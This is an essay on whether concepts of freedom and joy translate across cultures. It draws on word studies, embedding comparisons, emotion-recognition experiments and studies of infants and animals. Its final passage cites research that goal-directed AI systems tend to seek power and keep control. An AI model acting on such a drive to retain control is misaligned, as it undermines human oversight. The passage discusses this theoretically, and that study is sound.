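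Lomas also recorded his own reactions to the words. He recognised some immediately, such as German *Treppenwitz*, a witty reply that comes to mind only after the conversation is over. He only half understood others, such as *Sehnsucht*, a bittersweet longing for a better life, for which psychologists have since developed a questionnaire. Words like *nirvana* and *Tao* seemed impossible for him to understand, and he thought that even a basic understanding might take a lifetime of practice. Of the words on his list, these religious ones are the most likely to have meanings that no paraphrase can convey. But if understanding them takes practice, people born in other cultures may still be able to learn them.

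### Saudade, amae, ubuntu and sati

Cortiz and Boggio (2022), in *Do you know "saudade"?*, describe saudade as deep sadness and melancholy at someone's absence. This fits a widow looking at her husband's photograph, but a student abroad can also feel saudade for her grandmother's cooking. Brazilians even end cheerful messages with *saudades*, much as English speakers write "miss you". The description also leaves out the pleasure people can take in the feeling. The seventeenth-century Portuguese writer Francisco Manuel de Melo called saudade an ill that people enjoy and a good that they suffer.

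A longer paraphrase of the Portuguese word "saudade" is "missing someone or something you love, with sadness at the absence and some pleasure in the memory." It still lacks the word's associations with Portuguese songs and poems, but an outsider could use it to judge correctly, in most new cases, whether the word applies. English speakers have rarely borrowed the word. The bossa nova song "Chega de Saudade" became "No More Blues" in English, a title that keeps the sadness but doesn't suggest that the singer misses anyone.

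Cortiz and Boggio also show how easily people can mistake a gap in a list for a gap in a language. Researchers in Brazil were adapting an English list of emotions for Portuguese, and their reviewers agreed to add saudade and *inveja*. But *inveja* means "envy", an ordinary English word that was missing from the list.

Japanese *amae*, which Wierzbicka contrasts with the ideal of freedom, is harder to paraphrase briefly. The psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi defines it as presuming that someone will accept one's inappropriate behaviour or request. A child who climbs onto her father's lap while he is trying to work may be showing amae. "Spoiled" and "dependent" describe some of the same behaviour, but both words imply disapproval. Japanese speakers criticise amae, especially in adults, but they can also find it endearing, and the word is related to *amai*, "sweet".

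Doi, the psychiatrist whom Wierzbicka quotes on *jiyū*, described visiting the United States, where he and his hosts didn't share this background. A man he had just met asked whether he was hungry and offered him ice cream. Doi was hungry, but he politely refused and waited for the man to insist, which he didn't. Both men understood every word, but Doi was relying on a kind of indulgence that his host didn't know to offer.

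Americans seem to recognise the feeling that Japanese speakers call "amae". Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi (2006) asked Japanese and American students to imagine a friend making an unreasonable request of them. Both groups felt closer to the friend than when they imagined the friend asking somebody else. Psychologists who write in English now use "amae" as a technical term, but few other English speakers use it.

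*Ubuntu*, a word in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages, is more clearly a value. The South African judge Yvonne Mokgoro translated it as "humaneness", and more fundamentally as personhood and morality. "Humaneness" suggests one person's kindness to another. Speakers often explain what this omits with a proverb that means "a person is a person through other people". They can also say that a cruel or selfish person lacks ubuntu, implying that he has failed to become fully human. So a good paraphrase has to include a view about what makes someone a person.

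South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 used "ubuntu" in its English text. Two years later, several judges appealed to it when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty. One of them was Ismail Mahomed, who came from an Indian family in Pretoria. He and the other judges had to apply the word to executions by a modern state, which the proverb does not mention. Critics have complained that ubuntu is too vague to decide legal cases, but they say the same about "dignity". By contrast, many people know "ubuntu" only as the name of a free computer operating system, and have learned little about its meaning except that it has something to do with kindness.

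English speakers have made much greater use of *sati*, a term from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, which they translate as "mindfulness". Lomas quotes the meditation teacher Jon Kabat-Zinn, who defines mindfulness as the awareness that comes from paying attention on purpose, in the present moment and without judging. According to Lomas, the Buddhist term also had ethical and spiritual dimensions that modern uses often omit. A burglar who listens calmly for footsteps might meet Kabat-Zinn's definition, but a Buddhist teacher could deny that this was right mindfulness.

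Millions of people have therefore learned the descriptive part of sati without the evaluation. They could have learned the evaluation too, since Lomas explains it in one English sentence, but they left it out because a technique for reducing stress was more useful to them than a path to enlightenment.

### Can we trust the list?

Lomas's list can show that a word exists, but we can't use it to estimate how many untranslatable words there are or which cultures have the most. About 500 of the nearly 800 words he added between 2016 and 2017 came from visitors to his website, and people who find a striking word are more likely to write to him than people who notice that two languages match well. He found most of the other 300 by following one word to related ones in the texts that discuss it, which favoured languages that scholars had already written about. Seven languages, all European except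 Chinese and Japanese, supplied 73 of his 134 words for positive feelings, while Swahili supplied one.

English is also an odd standard for what counts as untranslatable. Danish *hygge* (roughly "cosiness") is on the list because English has no exact match, but Norwegians use the same word and Dutch has the similar *gezellig*. A Dane might equally list "fairness" as an untranslatable English word. Jung and colleagues found slightly more English emotion words without a Korean equivalent than the reverse.

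Some of the definitions also make ordinary words sound more remarkable than they are. In the MetaFilter discussion *Positive Lexicography* (2016), a commenter called the German entries sloppy. *Erlebnis* just means an experience, good or bad, and *Feierabend* is the time when someone finishes work. The commenter had heard *Schnapsidee*, an idea that seems to come from drinking, used only as a criticism. Lomas takes *fiero* from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who defines it as the enjoyment felt after meeting a difficult challenge, but in everyday Italian it is an adjective that usually just means "proud".

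Hygge shows why such definitions are hard to check. Nine popular books about it appeared in 2016, and many presented it as the secret of Danish happiness. But Danes reportedly also use the word for chatting with a friend or cycling in the sunshine. The word could refer to a deep sense of security in all these cases, or it could be a common word for having a nice time. To find out, someone would have to look at how Danes use it in hundreds of ordinary sentences.

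Lim, Stuart and colleagues (2024) propose a more systematic way to find words that are especially revealing of a culture, such as Russian *duša* ("soul") or Dutch *gezellig*. They argue that such words should have different statistical patterns of use from related words in other languages, so researchers could find them by comparing large collections of text instead of relying on someone to notice them.

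### Measuring whether translations match

The same kind of comparison can test words that do have a dictionary equivalent. For example, Italians rate *impressionato* as much less positive than "impressed", its apparent English equivalent.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They assumed that people use words with similar meanings in similar contexts. Using Wikipedia text in each language, a program gave every word a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar embeddings count as close neighbours.

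To compare English "Tuesday" with Danish *tirsdag*, the researchers found the 100 closest neighbours of "Tuesday", which included "Thursday", "evening" and "November". They translated these neighbours into Danish and measured how close each one was to *tirsdag*. If the words closest to "Tuesday" are also the closest to *tirsdag*, the two sets of figures have a high correlation. The researchers then did the same starting from the neighbours of *tirsdag*, and took the average:

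Alignment = (correlation from English to Danish + correlation from Danish to English) / 2

"Tuesday" and *tirsdag* matched very well, but "beautiful" and French *beau* did not. "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" were close to "beautiful", while their French translations were much further from *beau*. The closest neighbours of *beau* included the words for "brother" and "father", presumably because *beau-frère* and *beau-père* mean brother-in-law and father-in-law. The low score therefore comes partly from the use of *beau* in words for in-laws, which has little to do with French speakers' idea of beauty.

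Even within English, the same word doesn't match itself perfectly when the program reads different collections of text. The average for English compared with English was 0.53, which is a better standard for judging the other scores than a perfect 1:

| Comparison | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-matched words for numbers, time and relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| English with English, on average | 0.53 |
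| "food" | 0.42 |
| "dog" | 0.37 |
| "sad" | 0.32 |
| "water" | 0.28 |
| "move" | 0.14 |
| "feather" | 0.12 |

Thompson and colleagues divided the words into 21 subjects. Words for quantity, time and family relationships matched best, probably because each group forms a tightly structured system. For example, anyone who counts in tens will relate "five" to "ten" similarly. Words for the house, basic actions and motion matched worst. "Emotions and values" ranked seventh from the bottom, just below "social and political relations", which would include words for freedom.

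These results don't suggest that value words are unusually hard to translate, since words for clothes and household things scored slightly lower. A low score also need not mean a different concept. "Water" scored lower than "sad", although people presumably agree about water at least as much as about sadness. People in different places mention water in connection with different things, such as rivers, taps or irrigation, and the program counts these as differences in meaning.

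The scores agreed somewhat with human judgement, correlating at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 pairs of Dutch and English words were. That accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so the score for any single word is unreliable. The correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers averaged across the words in each subject. The scores predicted the Dutch ratings much better than shared words of the kind CLICS records did.

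Cultures that were more alike, as measured by 92 traits such as how people farm and marry, tended to have words that matched better. This held after Thompson and colleagues allowed for geography and the history of the languages. The link was strongest for food and drink, with a correlation of 0.29. For emotion words, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. How people farm and marry may have little to do with how they talk about feelings, or the scores for emotion words may be too noisy to show a connection. Words for social and political relations matched slightly better between peoples who got their food in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.15. This very small difference is in the direction we would expect if political freedom depends more on a society's way of life than joy does.

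*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) analyzed Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. It found that the relations between words within one subject are fairly similar across languages, but the relations between different subjects are less so. For example, "joy" might be near "delight" and far from "grief" in two languages, but closer to religion in one and to food in the other. Lewis et al. also found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones, such as "hand" and "tree", while Thompson and colleagues found no significant difference. If Lewis et al. are right, freedom and joy should vary more than most everyday words.

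### When people compare emotion words

Text can show only how people write, but Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked people directly in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (2025). They had 25 translators independently put 57 English emotion words into Korean. On average, only 66.5% of the translators agreed on a word, so four more bilingual experts settled the final list. Then 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers, each in their own language, rated how similar pairs of these emotions were.

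The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72. Both groups mostly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but they grouped some emotions differently. English speakers put "unhappiness" near despair and hopelessness, while Korean speakers put its equivalent near anger and exasperation. English speakers also considered joy and awe more alike than Korean speakers did.

A correlation of 0.72 leaves about 48% of the variation unshared. Some of this must be noise, because two groups of English speakers wouldn't agree perfectly either. But Kwon and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to rate the pairs, and the models' ratings correlated at 0.91 and 0.93 with the English speakers', so the English ratings must be fairly reliable. Each pair received about as many Korean ratings as English ones, so the Korean ratings are probably not much noisier, and most of the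 gap between the two groups seems to be real. Even when the models answered in Korean, they agreed more with the English speakers than with the Korean speakers.

People in different countries also use supposedly equivalent words differently. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) compared 50 terms for emotions in music in the United States, Brazil and South Korea. "Romantic" and Portuguese *romântica* matched closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but 22 of the Korean terms and 26 of the Brazilian ones differed notably from their English dictionary equivalents. "Energetic" was highly correlated with the Brazilian word for "vibrant".

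Researchers now often use language models to make such comparisons, but the results can depend on how the models were trained. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) tested 13 models and found that translated words had closely matching embeddings only in models trained on pairs of translations or trained to recognise similar meanings. A model trained on translations has learned to treat dictionary equivalents as the same, so its matching embeddings are poor evidence that the words mean the same thing. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate program on each language.

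Jung and colleagues used models trained on Korean and English to look for lexical gaps, which are words with no equivalent in the other language. They measured how close each emotion word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. As expected, words without an equivalent were usually further from their nearest neighbour. But when the researchers compared a Korean word that had no English equivalent with one that did, their method correctly identified the gap only about 81% of the time, and 76% of the time for English words. Some of the errors must come from the models. Others may occur because a word with an official equivalent can match it no better than an "untranslatable" word matches its nearest neighbour.

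### Missing words and misleading equivalents

A missing word is easier to notice than an inexact match. A translator who finds no English word for *sobremesa* adds an explanation, but one who finds a Korean word for "unhappiness" in the dictionary carries on. An English reader who learns that a Korean woman is "unhappy" with her marriage may imagine despair when she is closer to exasperation, and neither of them has any reason to ask what the word means.

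Misleading equivalents are therefore a larger obstacle to conveying a value concept than missing ones, and they also seem to be more common. Between Korean and English, about one in ten emotion adjectives had no equivalent, while nearly half of the Korean terms for emotions in music differed notably from their English translations. The studies used different words and standards, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

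Most of these differences, though, are small enough that an explanation can correct them once someone notices them. A word's valence often survives translation. *I don't just 'love you', I 'saranghae'* (2026), a student thesis on Korean television subtitles, found this for emotion words with no exact English match. The most serious mistakes change whether a word is praise or criticism. A reader who took *ziyou* in the old Chinese ballad to mean "freedom" would think the mother was accusing her son of something admirable.

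## Experiments and surveys beyond vocabulary

Researchers can avoid some translation problems by studying sounds, choices and reactions that involve few words. If people who speak unrelated languages hear happiness in the same sound, their agreement can't come from shared vocabulary. No particular sound expresses freedom, so the evidence for it comes from surveys of what people value and from how babies and animals react when they lose control of something.

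### Laughter in Namibia

The Himba are semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia. In *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009) tested whether 29 Himba adults with no exposure to Western culture could recognise emotions in English speakers' laughs, screams, sobs and other wordless sounds. They gave the same test to 25 British adults.

Participants first heard a short story in their own language. In one story, a child tickles someone, who finds it very funny. They then heard two sounds and pointed to the source of the one the person in the story would make. Each of the nine emotions had four trials, and guessing would score about 50%. Some stories differed between the two groups. According to Penn State's textbook chapter *Positive Emotions*, the British story about achievement involved a job offer, while the Himba one involved killing a lion single-handed.

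These scores follow from the test statistics that Sauter and colleagues published:

| Emotion in the story | British listeners | Himba listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement (laughter) | 97% | 83% |
| Disgust | 99% | 74% |
| Surprise | 92% | 73% |
| Fear | 99% | 70% |
| Sadness | 95% | 65% |
| Anger | 95% | 64% |
| Achievement (cheers) | 99% | Not reliably above chance |
| Relief | 91% | Not reliably above chance |
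| Sensual pleasure | 86% | Not reliably above chance |

Himba listeners did best with laughter, the only positive sound they reliably matched to its story. Sauter and colleagues count this as recognising happiness, but the story was about tickling. The story of the lion hunter who wants to celebrate seems closer to what English speakers call joy, and Himba listeners did not reliably match cheers to it.

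That failure may not be clear-cut, because with so few trials a score of about 60% could still have counted as no better than chance. In earlier tests, Disa Sauter had also found that Himba listeners could match triumph and relief to their stories. A fuller version of the study in 2010 added sounds from Himba speakers and played them to English listeners. Each group recognized the other's laughter and the five sounds of negative emotion or surprise, but recognition of the other positive sounds was not mutual.

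Sauter and colleagues suggest that people recognize laughter across cultures because it is very old. Other primates make laugh-like sounds when tickled, and human laughter may have begun in play between mothers and babies. Sauter and colleagues also suggest that people use most sounds of positive emotion to build ties within their own group, so outsiders don't need to understand them. But laughter also builds such ties, so this second idea is less convincing. *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech* points to how laughter sounds. It is loud, repetitive and unlike most other human sounds, whereas the play calls of most social mammals are hard to hear even from nearby.

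People also don't seem to need to hear laughter to learn it. Maja Makagon, Sumie Funayama and Michael Owren reported in 2008 that college students who had been deaf from birth laughed in fundamentally the same way as hearing students.

### When the task gives fewer clues

Listeners who are given a story know which emotion to listen for. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) removed the stories in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*. They asked 24 Himba adults and 24 visitors to a Boston science museum to describe the emotion in each sound in their own words.

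Himba participants called laughter amusement, or something close to it such as happiness, 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the Americans. For nearly every other sound, the Himba gave the expected answer less than 5% of the time. They often described what the person was doing, such as screaming, rather than what the person felt. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore lie in how they talk about sounds rather than in what they hear. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* adds that differences in language and schooling could have affected the comparison.

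Gendron and colleagues also checked whether each answer was at least positive or negative in the right way. Their results for the four positive sounds, as Penn State reports them, were:

| Sound | Named the intended emotion: US / Himba | Described it as positive: US / Himba |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 69% / 79% | 70% / 98% |
| "Woohoo" (triumph) | 6.5% / 0% | 72.5% / 68% |
| Sigh (relief) | 68% / 2% | 68% / 20% |
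| "Mmm" (pleasure) | 45% / 5% | 48.5% / 19% |

Most people in both groups heard something good in "woohoo", but hardly anyone in either group called it triumph. We would expect this if excited cheering conveys a good feeling but not exactly which one. Sighs and murmurs did not convey even a good feeling to most Himba listeners.

In a second experiment, Gendron and colleagues gave 37 Himba adults stories and pairs of sounds, much as Sauter had. This time the participants did better than chance only when the two sounds differed in valence but had similar arousal, and they chose correctly only 61% of the time in that case. Gendron and colleagues concluded that people across cultures hear valence in a voice, but not particular emotions. The experiment supports this only weakly, because participants were at chance when the sounds differed in both valence and arousal, even though the added difference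 in arousal should have made the task easier.

Sauter's team replied in 2015 that their own participants had beaten chance even when both sounds had the same valence. The overall scores were ambiguous because the wrong sound had the opposite valence in half of the trials. Someone who could hear only valence would get all of those right and guess the rest, averaging 75%, and the Himba did better than that only on laughter.

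The reply also said that Gendron's team had not properly checked whether participants understood the stories. Sauter's participants had to explain the intended emotion in their own words before hearing any sounds. In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) argue that this check, followed by several trials on the same emotion, may have taught participants the emotion concepts the researchers hoped they already had.

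To show how much such a task can help participants, Hoemann and colleagues chose six emotions with no single-word name in English, such as *gigil*, a Filipino word for the urge to squeeze something very cute. They made up a sound for each emotion and tested 55 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, as well as people in China and the United States. All three groups chose the sound assigned to each emotion more often than expected by chance. Nobody could have been born knowing sounds the researchers had just invented, so success on this kind of task doesn't prove that an emotion is universal.

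The same result is encouraging for teaching unfamiliar concepts. From a description of one or two sentences, Hadza listeners understood enough about *gigil* and the other emotions to choose a fitting sound. They may have worked out only how pleasant and energetic each feeling was, but that is a useful start towards learning the concept.

Laughter is the result both teams agree on, as *Laughter and culture* notes. Listeners can also tell more from laughter than whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. In *Detecting affiliation in colaughter across 24 societies* (2016), 966 people heard brief clips of two people laughing together and judged whether they were friends or strangers. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 67% by society, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, laughter carries traces of culture. *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter* (Kamiloğlu, Tanaka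 and colleagues, 2022) found that Dutch and Japanese listeners could tell whether a laughing person came from their own group.

Laughter is an imperfect sign of joy, though. People also laugh when they are nervous or want to please a boss, and a mother may cry with joy at her son's wedding. These experiments show that humans widely recognise playful amusement, but not that humans everywhere recognise joy as a single kind of feeling.

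### Rating things as good or bad

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Charles Osgood ran a much larger project on feelings about words. Heise (2014) describes in *Cultural variations in sentiments* how Osgood avoided simply translating English rating scales.

Osgood's collaborators in 21 communities asked local people which adjectives they associated with 100 familiar concepts, such as "mother", "danger" and "thunder". Local people then supplied an opposite for each adjective, which gave 50 scales per community. In each place, 200 teenage boys rated the 100 concepts on these scales. Osgood put all 1,050 scales into a single analysis to find which ones rose and fell together.

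Three groups of scales emerged, running from bad to good, from weak to strong, and from quiet to lively. Every community had all three. Because the scales came from local adjectives, this is good evidence that people in many cultures judge things as good or bad without learning to do so from an English questionnaire. The result also agrees with the finding that valence organises emotion words in many language families.

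The project eventually collected ratings of 620 concepts in 30 communities. Most of the data disappeared after Osgood fell ill, but Heise had bought a printout covering 17 communities from a university bookshop in 1978. He measured how far apart two communities were on a concept from their average ratings, each between −3 and +3:

Distance = √[(difference in goodness)² + (difference in strength)² + (difference in liveliness)²]

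The typical distance was 1.1 or 1.2, about the difference between "slightly good" and "quite good". The largest was 5.0, between German and Malaysian boys' ratings of wine. Correlations between any two communities' goodness ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, and only one was below 0.51. Communities agreed less about liveliness, where some correlations were negative. Heise concludes that cultures largely share a core of feeling about most things, for example that war is bad, mothers are good and children are weak.

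All of the raters were teenage boys, so girls or older people might have agreed less. The boys had grown up before satellite television and the internet, so global media are less likely to explain their agreement.

As with ratings of valence and arousal, concepts with very different meanings can get similar scores. The "good" scales also included pairs like "sweet" and "sour", so they don't separate what people enjoy from what they think is right.

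### How highly people rate freedom

In the value survey Shalom Schwartz introduced in 1992, people rate more than 50 items, including freedom, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz groups freedom with creativity, independence, curiosity and choosing one's own goals under a broader value called self-direction. In a later version, respondents read descriptions of people, such as a man who likes to make his own decisions, and rate how similar each person is to them.

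Schwartz's theory is mainly about how values fit together. A program calculates how people's ratings of different items correlate, then draws a map that places items with similar patterns of ratings close together. The ten values form a rough circle. Self-direction lies between stimulation, which covers novelty and excitement, and universalism, which covers tolerance and equality. It is roughly opposite conformity, tradition and security, so people who rate freedom unusually high tend to rate obedience relatively low.

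Researchers have found roughly this arrangement in dozens of countries, which is better evidence about meaning than a high rating would be. If people in one country took the local word for "freedom" to mean selfishness, the item should move towards power and away from tolerance. But the map doesn't show finer differences. Polish *wolność* and English "freedom" could occupy the same place on it even if only one of them suggested national independence.

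The arrangement did not appear in a small share of the early samples, many of them from rural areas or groups with little schooling. Schwartz suspected that these people were not used to rating abstract nouns. When he and his colleagues used the descriptions of people instead, they found the expected arrangement in South Africa and, with a few departures, among teenage girls in Uganda. Some groups had apparently seemed to organise their values differently only because they struggled with the first version of the questionnaire.

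People in different countries also tended to rank values in a similar order. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54. Self-direction, benevolence and universalism were consistently the three most important values, while power, tradition and stimulation came last. Hedonism was in the middle. In 83% of the samples, the ranking of the ten values correlated at 0.80 or more with the international average.

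On Schwartz's measures, Western Europeans still give more weight to following their own ideas and desires, while people in many African and Middle Eastern countries give more weight to maintaining their group and its traditions. But Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that ratings varied much more between people in the same country than between countries. We therefore learn fairly little about how much someone values freedom from knowing whether she comes from Ghana or Sweden.

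In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided self-direction into freedom to develop one's own ideas and freedom to decide one's own actions. A monk may have given up most of his freedom of action and still prize the freedom to develop his own ideas, so the original category combined two things that people can want separately.

### What an imported questionnaire can hide

People who fill in Schwartz's survey have to rate freedom because it is on the list, even if they have never thought of it as a value. The survey also won't show whether the list leaves out the value that matters most to them.

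In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Bond asked Chinese scholars to name basic values for Chinese people, turned their answers into a list of 40 values, and gave it to students in 22 countries. The list included filial piety, thrift, having a sense of shame and having few desires, but not freedom or pleasure.

The students' answers revealed a dimension of persistence, thrift and respect for status that Geert Hofstede's Western survey had missed. So a questionnaire from one culture can miss values that people elsewhere readily recognise. But the absence of freedom from Bond's list doesn't show that Chinese people don't value it, because he had asked scholars, who were likely to mention the Confucian tradition and might have left out other values.

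Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with a whole dictionary. Anu Aavik and Jüri Allik (2002) collected 560 Estonian words for values, reduced them to 78, and asked 294 people to rate how important each was to them. The answers formed six groups, which Aavik and Allik called benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. Several closely match Schwartz's values, although the words came from Estonian. Hedonism has its own group, while the nearest thing to freedom is split between broadmindedness and self-realisation. But Estonia has a long history of contact with its European neighbours, so a similar match in a language like Hadza would be stronger evidence.

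Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) found a difference between two groups of American children that even a good survey might miss. They gave word puzzles to the children, who were aged seven to nine. Some chose which puzzles to do, while others were told that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. White children did best, and later played longest with the puzzles, when they had chosen for themselves. Asian American children did best when they thought their mother had chosen, second best when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when they thought the experimenter had chosen.

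If freedom means deciding for oneself, the two groups seem to value it differently, but both did worse when a stranger decided for them. The Asian American children may have treated their mother's choice as partly their own rather than as outside interference. A survey item about making one's own decisions would show the difference between the groups but not their similar response to a stranger's choice.

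### Babies who lose control

Babies' reactions are useful evidence about what comes before culture. Linda Camras and colleagues (1992) studied American and Japanese babies aged five and twelve months. An experimenter gently held each baby's wrists so it couldn't move its arms. Babies from both countries soon became upset and made the same kinds of faces. At five months the American babies protested sooner, but by twelve months this difference had disappeared.

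The babies might have disliked the feeling of the experimenter's hands. Michael Lewis, Steven Alessandri and Margaret Sullivan (1990) avoided this problem by tying a string to the wrists of babies aged two to eight months. When a baby pulled the string, a picture of a smiling baby appeared and music played for a few seconds. Other babies saw the picture and heard the music whatever they did. The babies who had control smiled more as they learned. When the experimenters disconnected the string, these babies pulled harder and made more angry faces. Once the string worked again, they looked interested and happy again.

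Losing the string also meant losing the music, which could have made the babies angry. Sullivan and Lewis (2003) therefore included a condition in which the pictures and music continued but no longer depended on the baby's pulling. Angry expressions increased there too. Babies a few months old seem able to enjoy making something happen, and to object when they no longer can, even if it keeps happening.

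Babies don't object to every restriction. Many parents swaddle their babies because it calms them. A sleepy baby who isn't trying to move loses little by being restrained, compared with a baby reaching for a toy. Babies seem to get upset when something stops them from doing what they are trying to do, which resembles the common theme of the European words for freedom.

Older babies also distinguish between kinds of obstruction. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult pass toys to babies across a table. Sometimes the adult teasingly held a toy back, and sometimes tried to hand it over but dropped it. Babies of nine months and older were more impatient when the adult wouldn't give them the toy than when the adult couldn't. Six-month-olds showed no such difference. Josep Call and colleagues had found a similar pattern in chimpanzees in 2004. Judging that a border guard restricts your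 freedom but a mountain doesn't is far more complicated, but it may build on this early sensitivity to what other people are willing to do.

### Animals that choose to choose

An animal may prefer to have options because they usually bring more food. To find out whether it values choice itself, researchers have to keep the rewards equal.

In 1980, A. Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden tested whether pigeons prefer having a choice. A pigeon could peck to reach either a stage with several working keys or a stage with only one. Both stages produced the same amount of food, and the pigeons moderately preferred the one with several keys. Catania suggested that evolution might favour such a preference because a second source of food is useful if the first one fails.

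Bonnie Perdue and colleagues (2014) tested capuchin and rhesus monkeys that did short computer tasks for food. On each trial, a monkey could touch one symbol to choose the order of its tasks, or another to have the computer decide. Either way, it did the same number of tasks and earned about the same amount of food. With enough practice, every monkey preferred to choose when the alternative was a random order.

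The monkeys might have wanted to choose only because it gave them an order they liked. So the computer began to assign each monkey an order that monkey had chosen before. The preference weakened, but some monkeys still preferred to choose. Much of the appeal of choice therefore came from getting a better order, though perhaps a little came from choosing itself.

Control can also have lasting effects. Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux (1986) raised some young rhesus monkeys in cages where they could press levers and pull chains to get food and treats. Another group received the same things at the same times but could not control them. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy monster and explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily.

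Wild animals can care more about who is in control. In the 1960s the zoologist J. Lee Kavanau gave captive white-footed mice a switch that turned a motorised running wheel on and off. The mice often turned the wheel on and ran in it, but when Kavanau turned it on, they quickly turned it off. A wheel that starts by itself might be frightening, so this doesn't show that the mice resented interference itself, but it does show that they wanted more from the wheel than just running.

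### Play and pleasure in other species

Rats chirp at around 50 kilohertz when they play together, well above the human hearing limit of about 20 kilohertz. In the late 1990s Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that young rats also chirp when a person tickles them, and that they chase the hand that tickled them. Sauter and colleagues cite this research as a sign that laughter has deep evolutionary roots.

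In *Neural correlates of ticklishness in the rat somatosensory cortex* (2016), Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht recorded from the part of rats' brains that responds to touch on the trunk. Many cells there became more active when the researchers tickled the rats and when the rats chased a researcher's hand without being touched. Stimulating this area made the rats chirp. When the researchers put the rats on a high platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious, tickling produced far fewer chirps.

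These findings make it likely that the chirps accompany a pleasant state. But rats also make calls in this range when they expect food, when they have taken amphetamines, and sometimes when a companion has just left, so a chirp may express eagerness more than enjoyment. Even if it expresses enjoyment, rats and humans might have inherited only a broad capacity for playful pleasure, which people later divided into amusement, joy and delight.

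The closest relatives of human laughter are the play calls of great apes. Marina Davila Ross and colleagues (2009) tickled young orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and human babies, and compared the recordings. A family tree they built from the sounds alone matched the one biologists had built from genes. This is hard to explain unless laughter descends from the play calls of a common ancestor.

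### Do these reactions belong to the concepts?

A baby pulling at a string that has stopped working is not thinking about freedom, and a chirping rat presumably has no concept of joy. Someone who believes that value concepts are products of culture can accept every experiment described here and say that the concepts merely refer to these feelings and drives. Most animals rest, for example, but nobody could work out the Sabbath from watching a cat sleep, because what makes a day of rest the Sabbath comes from a particular religion.

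This argument works well for much of political freedom. A learner could not infer from the string experiment that a contented slave is unfree, or that a newspaper should be able to insult a minister. A two-year-old who screams when his father stops him running into the road is reacting to the same kind of obstruction, and hardly anyone thinks the father is a tyrant. People had to develop ideas about who may stop whom, and they disagree about them.

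On the other hand, the early reactions may explain why people everywhere can learn a concept of freedom so easily. Children already know what it is like to be stopped from doing something they want to do, so an adult only has to give them a word for it. A culture could extend or restrict that concept, but would have trouble replacing it with one in which nobody minded being stopped. The Sabbath is different because children have no earlier experience that resembles keeping it.

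The case for a root is stronger for joy. When a child learns the word "happy", the word refers mostly to a feeling, so culture has less to add. The evidence about sounds still limits how specific this root can be. Tickling and rough play make human babies laugh and rats chirp, but the joy of hearing that a neighbour's missing child is safe involves beliefs that no rat has. We don't know whether that joy is the same feeling with a more complicated cause, or a different feeling that people have learned to call by the same name.

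### Minds without a mammal's body

Laughter requires lungs and a voice, and tickling requires skin. An alien without them might have no reason to connect joy with shaking and gasping. A preference for control seems less closely tied to the body, since pigeons, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, also prefer to have a choice.

Insects are even more distant from humans. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk past small wooden balls on their way to food. The bees often turned aside to roll the balls, one of them 117 times, although they got no reward for it. Clint Perry and colleagues (2016) trained bees to expect sugar water at one colour and plain water at another. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water flew faster towards a colour in between, as if more optimistic. A drug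 that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, removed the effect. These results suggest that something similar to a good mood can exist in a very different body, though they don't prove that bees feel anything.

A bee still has a body to feed. For a mind without one, we can ask whether control would be useful at all. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which is how much an agent can affect what it will later observe:

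Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If chance doesn't affect the outcomes, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If someone locks it in one room, where its actions make no difference, its empowerment falls to 0.

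*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proved that in many simple environments, most possible goals make it worthwhile to keep options open. An intelligent system with goals might therefore represent control and try to keep it, even if it never had an infancy. This supports Minsky's expectation that an alien could form a bare notion of being unhindered.

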